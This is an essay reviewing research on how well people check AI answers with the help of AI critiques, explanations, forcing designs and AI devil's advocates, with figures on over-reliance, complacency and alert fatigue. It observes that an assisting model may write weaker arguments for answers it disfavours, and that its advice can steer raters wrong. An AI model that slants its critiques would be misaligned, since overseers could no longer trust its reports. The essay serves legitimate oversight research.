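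Raters couldn't see which answer Sonnet ranked highest, so they weren't simply deferring to its ranking. But Sonnet also wrote the reasons for every answer, and it may write a weaker case for an answer it rates as unlikely. A model could likewise write weaker criticism of an answer it rates highly.

Following the model didn't always save time. On one question about which of two replies a user had preferred, three unaided raters took 27 to 80 seconds and all chose correctly. Three raters with subtasks spent 57 to 347 seconds working through the model's questions, and all chose the wrong reply. Gemini had already answered these questions, such as which reply was more empathetic, and its answers favoured the wrong one. On a test of cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, which left raters little to do except review them.

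The drop in accuracy on unsafe plans is especially worrying for oversight. Unaided raters correctly refused 89.7% of detailed plans for unsafe household tasks. The rate fell to 81.2% with suggested answers and 84.9% with subtasks, while accuracy on safe plans rose.

The help may not have caused these drops. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of random assignment, so the groups may have differed. "Model wrong" refers to the model's separate answer, which may differ from the advice raters saw. On one set of factual questions, for instance, the models could search the web when answering by themselves but not when helping raters. Suggested answers lowered accuracy on those questions by 26 points, and some of that loss may come from worse advice rather than less careful checking. On a small set of questions about bias and fairness, both kinds of help raised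 accuracy by more than 30 points.

### Which part of the help does the damage

*Human-AI Complementarity*, a fact-checking study from Google DeepMind, varied what a single assistant displayed, which makes it easier to tell good help from bad. The researchers split raters into ten groups of about 72, one of them unaided. The table compares the aided groups with the unaided one on the sentences the assistant was least confident about.

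| What raters saw | When the assistant's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Verdict and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Verdict alone | More accurate | Lower, but possibly by chance |
| Search results and selected quotations | More accurate | No clear change |
| Search results alone | No clear change | No clear change |
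| Two opposing outputs, as in a debate | No clear change | No clear change |

When the assistant misjudged a sentence, showing raters both its reasoning and its verdict roughly halved their odds of judging that sentence correctly. This happened even though every version of the help carried a warning that it could be misleading. Offering some raters double their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy didn't reduce over-reliance either. As with the subtasks, raters weren't rushing, since every kind of help made them slower.

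The debate may have been a ritual. Raters who saw it judged sentences about as well as unaided raters, whichever verdict was right, and the researchers think the raters may have ignored it. The debate was twice as long as any other version, and the assistant hadn't been trained to argue both sides.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested help that people believed was an independent check. They asked 162 people to judge facts, such as where a study took place and what it found, that a model had extracted from three articles about protecting endangered animals. On average, 30% of the model's answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw a model's explanation.

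The researchers told the third group that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. In fact, the model that had produced the answers also wrote the explanations, with instructions to justify each answer. Even so, its explanations sometimes contradicted a wrong answer.

Irons and colleagues report accuracy and the share of answers people accepted. With 30% of the answers wrong, those two figures also give the catch rate:

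catch rate = (accuracy − share accepted + 0.30) / 0.60

| What people saw | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Catch rate | Seconds per correct judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 85.7% | 91% | 74% | 45.8 |
| Three paragraphs | 83.1% | 84% | 81% | 33.0 |
| Explanation | 80.8% | 98% | 41% | 25.4 |

The differences in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance, but people with explanations missed about six in ten wrong answers. They were as confident in their judgements as the other groups, and they trusted the AI that produced the answers more than the other groups did. However, they trusted the explanations no more than the other groups trusted the article or the paragraphs.

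In signal detection terms, these averages give nearly the same sensitivity (d′) in all three groups, at 1.8 to 2.0, but the criterion (c) was 0.35 with the full article and about 1.2 with the explanation. With the explanation, people seem to have been about as able to tell right answers from wrong ones, but they needed much stronger grounds to reject an answer. Some of the errors they did catch may have been identified in the explanation itself.

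This experiment can't show that people chose to check less, because those given explanations couldn't see the article. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave people that choice. Their 208 participants saw an AI's verdict on a claim and could click to open the two documents behind it. They used the documents less often when the screen also showed an explanation, but turned to them when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed.

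So people partly used an explanation in place of the evidence, even though they called the evidence the most useful thing on the screen. They may use evidence even less when it is harder to reach. In an earlier experiment that Warren and colleagues describe, sources were behind web links, and people opened at least one link only 22% to 28% of the time.

A critique that only points the tenant to clause 14 of the lease works like a quotation, but it also gives a verdict if it adds that the answer is still correct. The OpenAI labelers who found more flaws with critiques saw objections to particular points and had the passage in front of them.

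### Giving up on "I don't know"

Checkers can accept an answer, reject it, or admit that they can't tell and pass it to someone who can. AI advice makes people much less willing to take the third option, according to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026).

In five experiments, researchers asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon. They chose these questions because the AI model they used almost always got them wrong. In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without the AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. In a repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%.

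People with access to the AI answered more questions but got fewer right. When no money was at stake, they were correct 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for people without it. The advice must therefore have replaced some correct answers, as well as supplying answers to questions people would otherwise have skipped. In the experiment that measured confidence, people's confidence averaged 76 out of 100 with the AI and 30 without.

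Financial incentives made people who could consult an AI slightly more willing to decline a question. In one experiment, people gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. With a reminder of this on every question, people who could consult the AI declined 8% of the time, up from 2% without payment. People without the AI declined 41% of the time under the same payments. Declining fell just as sharply when the advice appeared automatically, so the drop didn't depend on people asking for it.

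Marcoccia and colleagues haven't tested whether the effect is as strong when the AI is usually right. They also tested advice that gave an answer, and a critique may work differently. A critique might restore some of the doubt that the answer removed, because an objection the reader can't resolve is a good reason to say "I don't know".

### Complacency and habituation

All these experiments were short, but critiques become a ritual through repetition. Over time, a checker may become complacent, checking less because they believe a machine has already checked. They may also become habituated, responding less and less to a warning that keeps turning out not to matter.

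Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed much of the research on complacency in 2010. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* summarises their view that complacency is closely related to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output because that takes less effort than working out the answer. In both cases people monitor the machine too little, and attention plays a central part. Both tend to increase when workload is heavy.

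*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* defines complacency as monitoring an automated system, checking it less often than one should, and missing errors as a result. By this definition, a checker who skims answers from a model that never errs isn't complacent. Researchers have found complacency in experts as well as novices, and more often with highly reliable systems. In one experiment, people detected more failures when the machine was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the job by hand.

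People may also miss rare errors because they have been checking for a long time. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a paper about pilots, describes research in which people got worse at detecting infrequent, unpredictable signals the longer they watched for them. A checker reading the eightieth answer of the day could miss an error even if their trust in the model hasn't grown.

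Doctors call habituation to warnings "alert fatigue." Prescribing software warns them about allergies and drug interactions, and a doctor who sees many irrelevant warnings may start dismissing every warning. Hospitals can measure the share of alerts that doctors dismiss, called the override rate. A high rate doesn't prove that doctors are careless, because dismissing a false alarm is the right response. Similarly, programmers on GitHub adopt a low share of AI code suggestions, but this doesn't prove that they are careless, because they may be right to reject them.

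A critic that is nearly always right encourages complacency, while frequent false alarms encourage habituation, so the two habits call for opposite changes in the critic. The same critic could also produce both, if a checker ignores its objections but assumes an answer is fine when it raises none.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, observed something like complacency within a single session. Each of 36 participants completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks despite a hidden defect in two. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

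Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

If that difference is real, a single success was enough to undo the extra care that followed a failure. But only six people contributed to the smaller group. The tasks also varied greatly in difficulty, although the difference remained after adjusting for that. In interviews beforehand, one regular AI user described the same process: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

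After the first three tasks, participants learned which of their solutions had worked. They fixed 28% of the hidden defects before this feedback and 51% afterwards. Everyone received the feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

### How many critiques are worth reading

Habituation can be a sensible response to a critic that often raises false alarms. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers and 50 of them (5%) are flawed. The critic raises false alarms on 285 (30%) of the 950 sound answers. If it also finds the flaw in every flawed answer, the checker gets 335 critiques, of which 50 (15%) identify a real flaw.

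That is the best case. If the critic identifies the flaw in only 80% of the flawed answers and stays silent about the rest, 40 of its 325 critiques are worth reading, or about one in eight. In general, let *p* be the share of answers with a flaw, *h* the share of those flaws the critic identifies, and *f* the share of sound answers it objects to:

share of critiques worth reading = *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

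| Flawed answers | Flaws identified | False alarms on sound answers | Critiques per 1,000 answers | Worth reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 30% | 335 | 50 (15%) |
| 5% | 80% | 30% | 325 | 40 (12%) |
| 5% | 80% | 6% | 97 | 40 (41%) |
| 1% | 80% | 30% | 305 | 8 (3%) |
| 5% | 100% | 100% | 1,000 | 50 (5%) |

The last row describes a model that must criticise every answer. The 6% false-alarm rate in another row is roughly the rate at which the Qwen models rejected correct maths solutions when they reasoned first. If 5% of answers are flawed and the model identifies 80% of the flaws, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 4% for half of the critiques to be worth reading.

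At two minutes each, the 325 critiques would take nearly 11 hours, or about 16 minutes for each error found. That is a reasonable use of time if the errors are wrong drug doses, but someone has to read the 325th critique as carefully as the first. Most people would learn from experience to stop reading, because a checker who dismissed every critique unread would be right 88% of the time, and any ten critiques in a row have about a one in four chance of all being false alarms.

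A smaller share of critiques is worth reading as the model that writes the answers improves. If only 1% of its answers are flawed and the critic's false-alarm rate stays the same, about 1 critique in 38 is worth reading. Developers who improve the model therefore have to reduce the critic's false alarms too, or the critiques will become less useful.

The calculation can also include complacency. Suppose a checker would catch 40% of errors unaided but stops searching when given a critic that identifies 80% of them. The checker then has to act on more than half of the valid critiques to catch more errors than before. If habituation leads the checker to act on only a quarter of them, the catch rate falls to 20%, half the unaided rate.

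### What happens over weeks

A search found no studies that followed the same people through weeks of reading a model's critiques. The closest evidence comes from studies of other kinds of help or from simulations.

Google DeepMind repeated its fact-checking experiment with more practised raters. On the sentences where the assistant was least confident, raters without help were right 74.1% of the time, compared with 70.0% for raters who saw everything, including the assistant's verdict and confidence. The lower score doesn't necessarily mean that raters had grown complacent. The assistant did badly on these sentences, so the better the raters became, the more accuracy they could lose by following it. The researchers also compared groups rather than tracking how each person changed.

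*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports three surveys over about six months at an academic institute. By the last one, all respondents used ChatGPT, and 95.7% used it daily. The surveys asked about people's habits and their confidence that they could verify its answers, but didn't test critiques. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), conversations with an AI corrected people's false beliefs at the time but gave them no lasting skill at spotting misinformation. That is a reason to doubt that reading critiques alone will teach people to find flaws.

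Colleagues may also influence how often people check. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) describes a simulation in which checking collapsed when people could see others using AI output unchecked, and became nearly universal when they could clearly see others checking. The simulation depends on assumptions about how strongly people copy each other. The paper's list of what researchers still need to measure in real work includes how often people verify each task and how that changes with what their peers do.

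An organisation that already uses critiques could collect some of this evidence. Gaube and colleagues distinguish overseers who correct single outputs from those who watch for problems across many tasks over days or weeks. The second group could add answers with known flaws to a checker's ordinary work and compare the catch rate in the first week with the rate two months later. Some of these flaws should come with a valid critique and some with none. If the checker starts missing flaws that come with a critique, the likely cause is habituation. If the catch rate falls only for flaws without one, that would suggest complacency, which the override rate alone could not reveal.

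## Does it help to make people act on an objection?

A checker who has started to skip critiques might pay attention again if the software required them to give their own verdict first or reply to the objection. This requirement would be worthwhile if people benefit mainly from doing the thinking themselves. If the benefit comes from what the critique says, developers only need to write better critiques and make sure people read them.

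### Thinking of the objections yourself

Some of the best-known evidence for making people work through an objection predates language models. In *Considering the Opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) argued that many biases arise because people don't think of possibilities that contradict their current beliefs. In two experiments with 150 participants in total, they had people consider the opposite while weighing evidence on social issues or testing an impression of someone's personality. For example, someone reading a study that supports the death penalty could ask whether its methods would seem as sound if the results had gone the other way. Considering the opposite reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Telling checkers to "review carefully" is closer to the less effective instruction.

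Lord and colleagues sometimes told people to consider the opposite and sometimes gave them materials that made the opposing possibility easier to notice. The experiments therefore don't prove that people have to come up with that possibility themselves. A good critique might have the same effect as those materials.

Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer studied anchoring, in which a number people see first pulls their own estimates towards it, much as a model's answer may influence a checker. When they asked experts to list arguments against the number, it influenced the experts less.

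Asking for more objections can backfire, however. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, studied hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that its outcome was predictable. Participants listed either two or ten ways the event could have turned out differently. Those who listed two showed no significant hindsight bias, but those who had to list ten found it difficult and became more biased, presumably because they took the difficulty as a sign that few other outcomes had been possible. Schwarz, Sanna and colleagues (2007) review similar results for other judgements, in which people respond to how easily thoughts come to mind as well as to their content.

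A follow-up, *Debiasing the hindsight bias* (2003), asked people to list either four or twelve thoughts about a college football game or the 2000 US presidential election. Listing twelve again made the bias worse, unless people blamed the difficulty of listing them on their own lack of knowledge.

These experiments were about past events, but the same thing could plausibly happen to someone checking a model's answer. A checker who has to find ten problems and can think of only three may conclude that the answer is sound, when they just don't know enough to find more. Asking for one or two would be safer. Reading ten objections from a model doesn't carry this risk, because the reader doesn't have to come up with them.

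### Deciding before seeing the answer

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three "cognitive forcing functions", which are ways to make people think before they accept an AI's suggestion. People made their own decision before seeing the suggestion, had to click to see it, or waited 30 seconds for it.

The 199 participants looked at photos of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but on a quarter of the meals it picked the wrong ingredient to remove. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

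| Meals | No AI | Suggestion and explanation shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Those the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing designs more than tripled people's success on the meals the AI got wrong, but these people still did much worse than people without any AI. With forcing, people followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient 48% of the time, compared with 64% when the suggestion appeared at once. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, and the published averages combine them, so the experiment is not good evidence that deciding before seeing the AI's suggestion works better than waiting for it.

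Overall accuracy hardly changed, so people must have done worse on the meals the AI got right. The figures in the table imply that their accuracy on those meals was about 72% with ordinary suggestions and 67% with forcing. If those rates held elsewhere, forcing would raise overall accuracy only when the AI was wrong more than about one time in five. That threshold is rough, because the five-point loss could be due to chance, and it treats both kinds of mistake as equally harmful.

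People rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. They also trusted these designs slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them often, but those differences weren't statistically significant. The people who liked and trusted the system least tended to do best when it was wrong, so a company that chose a checking tool by user satisfaction might choose one that catches few errors.

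People who enjoy demanding thought gained the most on the full task. When the AI was wrong, they found the best replacement 2% of the time without forcing and 11% with it. Other people went from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But both groups improved by similar amounts at identifying the ingredient to remove, so the extra effort seems to have helped most people notice the error even if they couldn't correct it.

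Deciding first doesn't always help. In the 2025 experiment on exercise advice, people who chose first followed the AI's wrong suggestions about as often as people who didn't. It also requires the checker to be able to do the task, so a first guess from a tenant who hasn't read the lease is of little use.

### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, question whether people need forcing at all. They argue that people choose, often without realising it, between doing a task themselves, verifying the AI's answer and simply relying on it. Each option has drawbacks, such as the time and mental effort it takes, and benefits, such as a reward for being right. People rely on the AI when the drawbacks of checking are too great for what they expect to gain.

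A simplified version of this argument says that checking is worthwhile when:

chance the answer is wrong × chance the check exposes the error × harm avoided > cost of checking

Suppose one in 20 of a model's answers about leases is wrong, and a mistake about notice costs a tenant $1,000. If reading the whole lease would expose 90% of errors, reading it saves the tenant $45 on average, but it takes an hour, and many people wouldn't spend an hour for that. If a critique points to clause 14, reading that clause might expose only 40% of errors, but it takes a minute and saves $20 on average. If the critique is only a general warning that leases vary, the tenant still has to read the whole lease.

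Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, explanations did not change how much people over-relied on the AI. On harder mazes, explanations reduced over-reliance, because checking one took much less effort than solving the maze. Over-reliance also fell when explanations were easier to check and when the reward for correct answers was larger. In the last study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy to understand and on those for harder mazes.

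This may be why explanations help so little on other tasks. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that reading an explanation of a comprehension question can take as much effort as reading the passage. It may also explain why doubling raters' pay didn't reduce over-reliance in Google DeepMind's fact-checking study. People can respond to a reward for accuracy only if they have a reasonably easy way to become more accurate, such as tracing the path through a maze.

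So people may ignore a critique because it saves them no work. In that case, giving them something specific to verify would be more useful than making them read the critique more slowly. But these studies used explanations of the AI's answer, so it is only an inference that the same applies to critiques.

### Objections only when trust is high

If constant objections lose their effect, a system could save them for moments when a person is most likely to accept a wrong answer. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tried this in *Adjust for Trust* with laypeople answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms. Each person worked through 30 problems. For each problem, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and made a final choice. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

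Doctors' trust in the AI affected whether they accepted its diagnoses. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower, but they also rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low.

GPT-4o wrote the counter-explanations, which gave one or two reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong without rejecting it. For example, a counter-explanation might support a diagnosis of bronchitis and then mention another possibility. One group never saw the counter-explanations, another always saw them, and a third saw them only when their trust was above 8.

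When trust was high, the selective objections reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23% and improved the accuracy of final decisions by 8% to 20%, depending on the task and the AI. Since accuracy rose, people weren't just becoming more suspicious in general, which would have made them reject more right answers too.

Showing the objections every time helped less. When laypeople with high trust worked with an overconfident AI, always showing objections made them less accurate than showing none. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people examine objections less closely when objections always appear. If so, reading them can start to become a ritual within 30 questions.

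When laypeople's trust was high, making them wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's answer also reduced their reliance mistakes and improved their decisions, even though they saw no objection. Some of the benefit of a critique may therefore come from the time people spend thinking about the answer while they read the critique.

Each group had only 30 laypeople or 20 doctors. The researchers analysed only problems on which the person's first answer differed from the AI's, so they can't say whether an objection helps when the checker and the AI make the same mistake. The method also needs a measure of trust. Srinivasan and Thomason couldn't accurately infer trust from people's behaviour, so a working system would have to keep asking people how much they trust the AI. Most checkers don't learn the right answer after every decision, so their trust may have little to do with how well the AI is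 performing.

OpenAI's code reviewer also withholds some objections, but based on its confidence in the bug report rather than on the programmer's level of trust. This is easier to implement, but it doesn't stop a trusting programmer from assuming the code is sound when the reviewer raises no objections.

### Short critiques that look like legal notices

In *It makes you think*, Microsoft researchers Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) tested critiques that people were free to ignore. They asked 24 people to shortlist either charities for grants or films for a family evening. An AI suggested criteria, such as grant size or box office takings. Half the participants also saw a "provocation" with each suggestion, a critique of no more than two sentences in a yellow box. For example, one critique was that a detailed proposal doesn't guarantee success.

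Several people said the critiques had changed their thinking. One person who had considered box office takings important gave them less weight after reading the critique. But another compared this kind of text to "legal jargon fluff" and was more likely to ignore critiques that didn't suggest an action. Participants also mentioned licence agreements and cookie notices, which people routinely ignore.

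The two groups took almost the same number of actions, 155 with provocations and 152 without. Shortlists varied more in the group with provocations, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The tasks had no right answers, so nobody could say which shortlists were better. The study had only about an even chance of detecting a large effect, so its failure to find one is weak evidence that provocations don't work.

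People who saw critiques agreed significantly less with the statement "I considered the possibility that the AI suggestion could be wrong", which is the opposite of what critiques are meant to achieve. They averaged 3.08 out of 5, compared with 4.08 without critiques. They also rated the system higher for providing security. The critiques may have led people to think that the AI was already looking for mistakes for them. However, Drosos and colleagues asked many questions, and some differences of this size would appear by chance.

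### AI as the devil's advocate in a group

A critic that joins a discussion is harder to ignore than an objection in a yellow box. Using an AI as the critic also avoids a problem with human devil's advocates, who can resent the role or lose friends over it. Recent experiments differ on whether an AI critic improves decisions or only the discussion.

In an early study, Chiang and colleagues (2024) added an AI devil's advocate to groups making risk predictions. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (Han and Martelaro, 2026) reports that the groups examined the information more carefully and that their decisions could improve under the right conditions.

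An AI critic can please people in unequal groups without affecting what they decide. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 96 people in South Korea into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors could decide whether the junior received a bonus. The instructions participants received led seniors to prefer a safe choice of team leader or contractor and juniors to prefer a riskier one.

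In some discussions, an AI raised its own counterarguments every eight messages. Juniors rated the overall process in these discussions 4.92 out of 7, compared with 3.79 without AI, and one said the AI's dissent made them feel less alone. But across the experiment, groups chose what the seniors preferred about 80% of the time, so juniors were more satisfied but didn't gain influence. Because there was no right answer, the experiment can't show that siding with the seniors made the decisions worse.

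In other discussions, the junior could also send objections privately to the AI, which rephrased them and posted them as its own. This was supposed to protect juniors, but their rating of the process fell to 2.92, and they felt less safe expressing disagreement. Some seniors said they had ignored or discounted the AI's messages. The seniors didn't know that these messages contained a person's real objections. Only 12 juniors used this version, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

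Han and Martelaro studied individual designers rather than groups, and their experiment comes closest to separating the effect of reading an objection from the effect of producing one. They asked 45 design students to improve a city website where residents report problems such as potholes. After all the students had written a first draft, one group reviewed their proposals without guidance. Another worked through written steps for finding conflicts between the people affected. The third received objections from an AI that followed the same steps. Students in this third group labelled each objection as useful or not and could mark which ideas they wanted the AI to challenge further.

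| Average per student | Unguided review | Written steps | AI objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ideas added | 2.13 | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Existing ideas edited | 0.53 | 1.60 | 1.93 |
| Reconsidered what makes a design effective (out of 7) | 4.00 | 5.47 | 5.47 |
| Thought they had achieved the design goal (out of 7) | 4.87 | 5.07 | 5.40 |

Students who got the AI's objections or the written steps edited more than students who reviewed alone, but the difference between the two kinds of help could be due to chance. The AI's objections were more specific, which helped some students act on them. One student had planned a chatbot to answer every question online. The AI objected that older residents might not use smartphones or computers, so the student changed the plan to have the chatbot pass conversations to the city's call centre. Three students with the written steps neither added nor revised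 any ideas, and one of them said it would take a day or two to work out the conflicts.

The students reconsidered more, but there is no evidence that their designs were better. Their own ratings of the designs didn't differ significantly, and the researchers didn't report ratings by independent judges. Some students felt more confident because the AI had "tested" their ideas. That confidence could be another form of false reassurance, since the objections came from imagined residents.

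The strongest result on decisions comes from *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 138 groups of three had to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. Each member knew some facts that the others didn't, as in the German hidden-profile experiments. An AI followed the discussion without knowing the facts about the candidates. It could summarise what people had said, encourage a quiet member to speak, or play devil's advocate when the group seemed to be agreeing too early.

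Without the AI, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) unanimously chose the best candidate. With it, 26 of 46 did (56.5%), whether the AI wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. Groups that received shared messages also mentioned more of the private facts about the best candidate, an average of 2.3 compared with 1.7. In the earlier German experiment with assigned roles, people had shared more facts without making better decisions.

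The gain can't all be credited to the devil's advocate, because nearly everyone also received a summary and the experiment had no version with only one kind of message. Groups with the AI were also much more likely to vote unanimously, and a group counted as right only if all three members agreed. Some of the improvement may have come from persuading the last member to join a correct majority. The task also suited discussion, because each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, so one member had a reason to favour the right candidate from the start.

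### Four ways to present the same objection

Take the critique that clause 14 of a lease may require two months' notice. A developer could present it to the tenant in any of these ways:

- **Attached:** the critique appears below the answer.
- **Delayed:** the tenant says how much notice they think the lease requires, then sees the answer and the critique.
- **Answered:** the tenant has to write whether clause 14 changes the answer, and why, before accepting it.
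- **Tied to a check:** the critique opens the lease at clause 14 and asks the tenant to find out who it covers.

None of the experiments compared all four on the same answers, so any ranking has to compare results from different tasks and different kinds of help.

An attached critique takes the least effort and is the easiest to ignore. Attached critiques helped in OpenAI's 2022 study, but the labelers' job there was to write down flaws, so they could use each critique immediately. The participants who saw provocations didn't have to act on them to finish their shortlists.

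Delay gives people a chance to form their own view, and the meal experiment suggests that some kind of delay or effort helps them catch errors. Delay helps people most when they already know enough to form a useful view. But it adds time to every answer, including the many that are right.

Requiring an answer should stop people from skipping the critique, but they can still type "not relevant" and move on. The wording may matter too. If the tenant has to explain why clause 14 doesn't apply, they will be defending the model's answer and may convince themselves that it is right. Asking whether the clause applies leaves both conclusions open. None of these experiments measured whether requiring a written reply raises the catch rate, so this is the least tested of the four.

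I think tying the objection to a check is the most promising approach, because the tenant can settle the matter by reading the clause, however persuasive the critique is. This fits the maze results and the logic puzzle and reproducible bug examples. But many objections have no quick check, and a passed check can reassure people too much, as may have happened to the programmers who missed hidden defects in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues. If clause 14 applies only to business tenants, the tenant has ruled out one objection, but another clause may still make the answer wrong.
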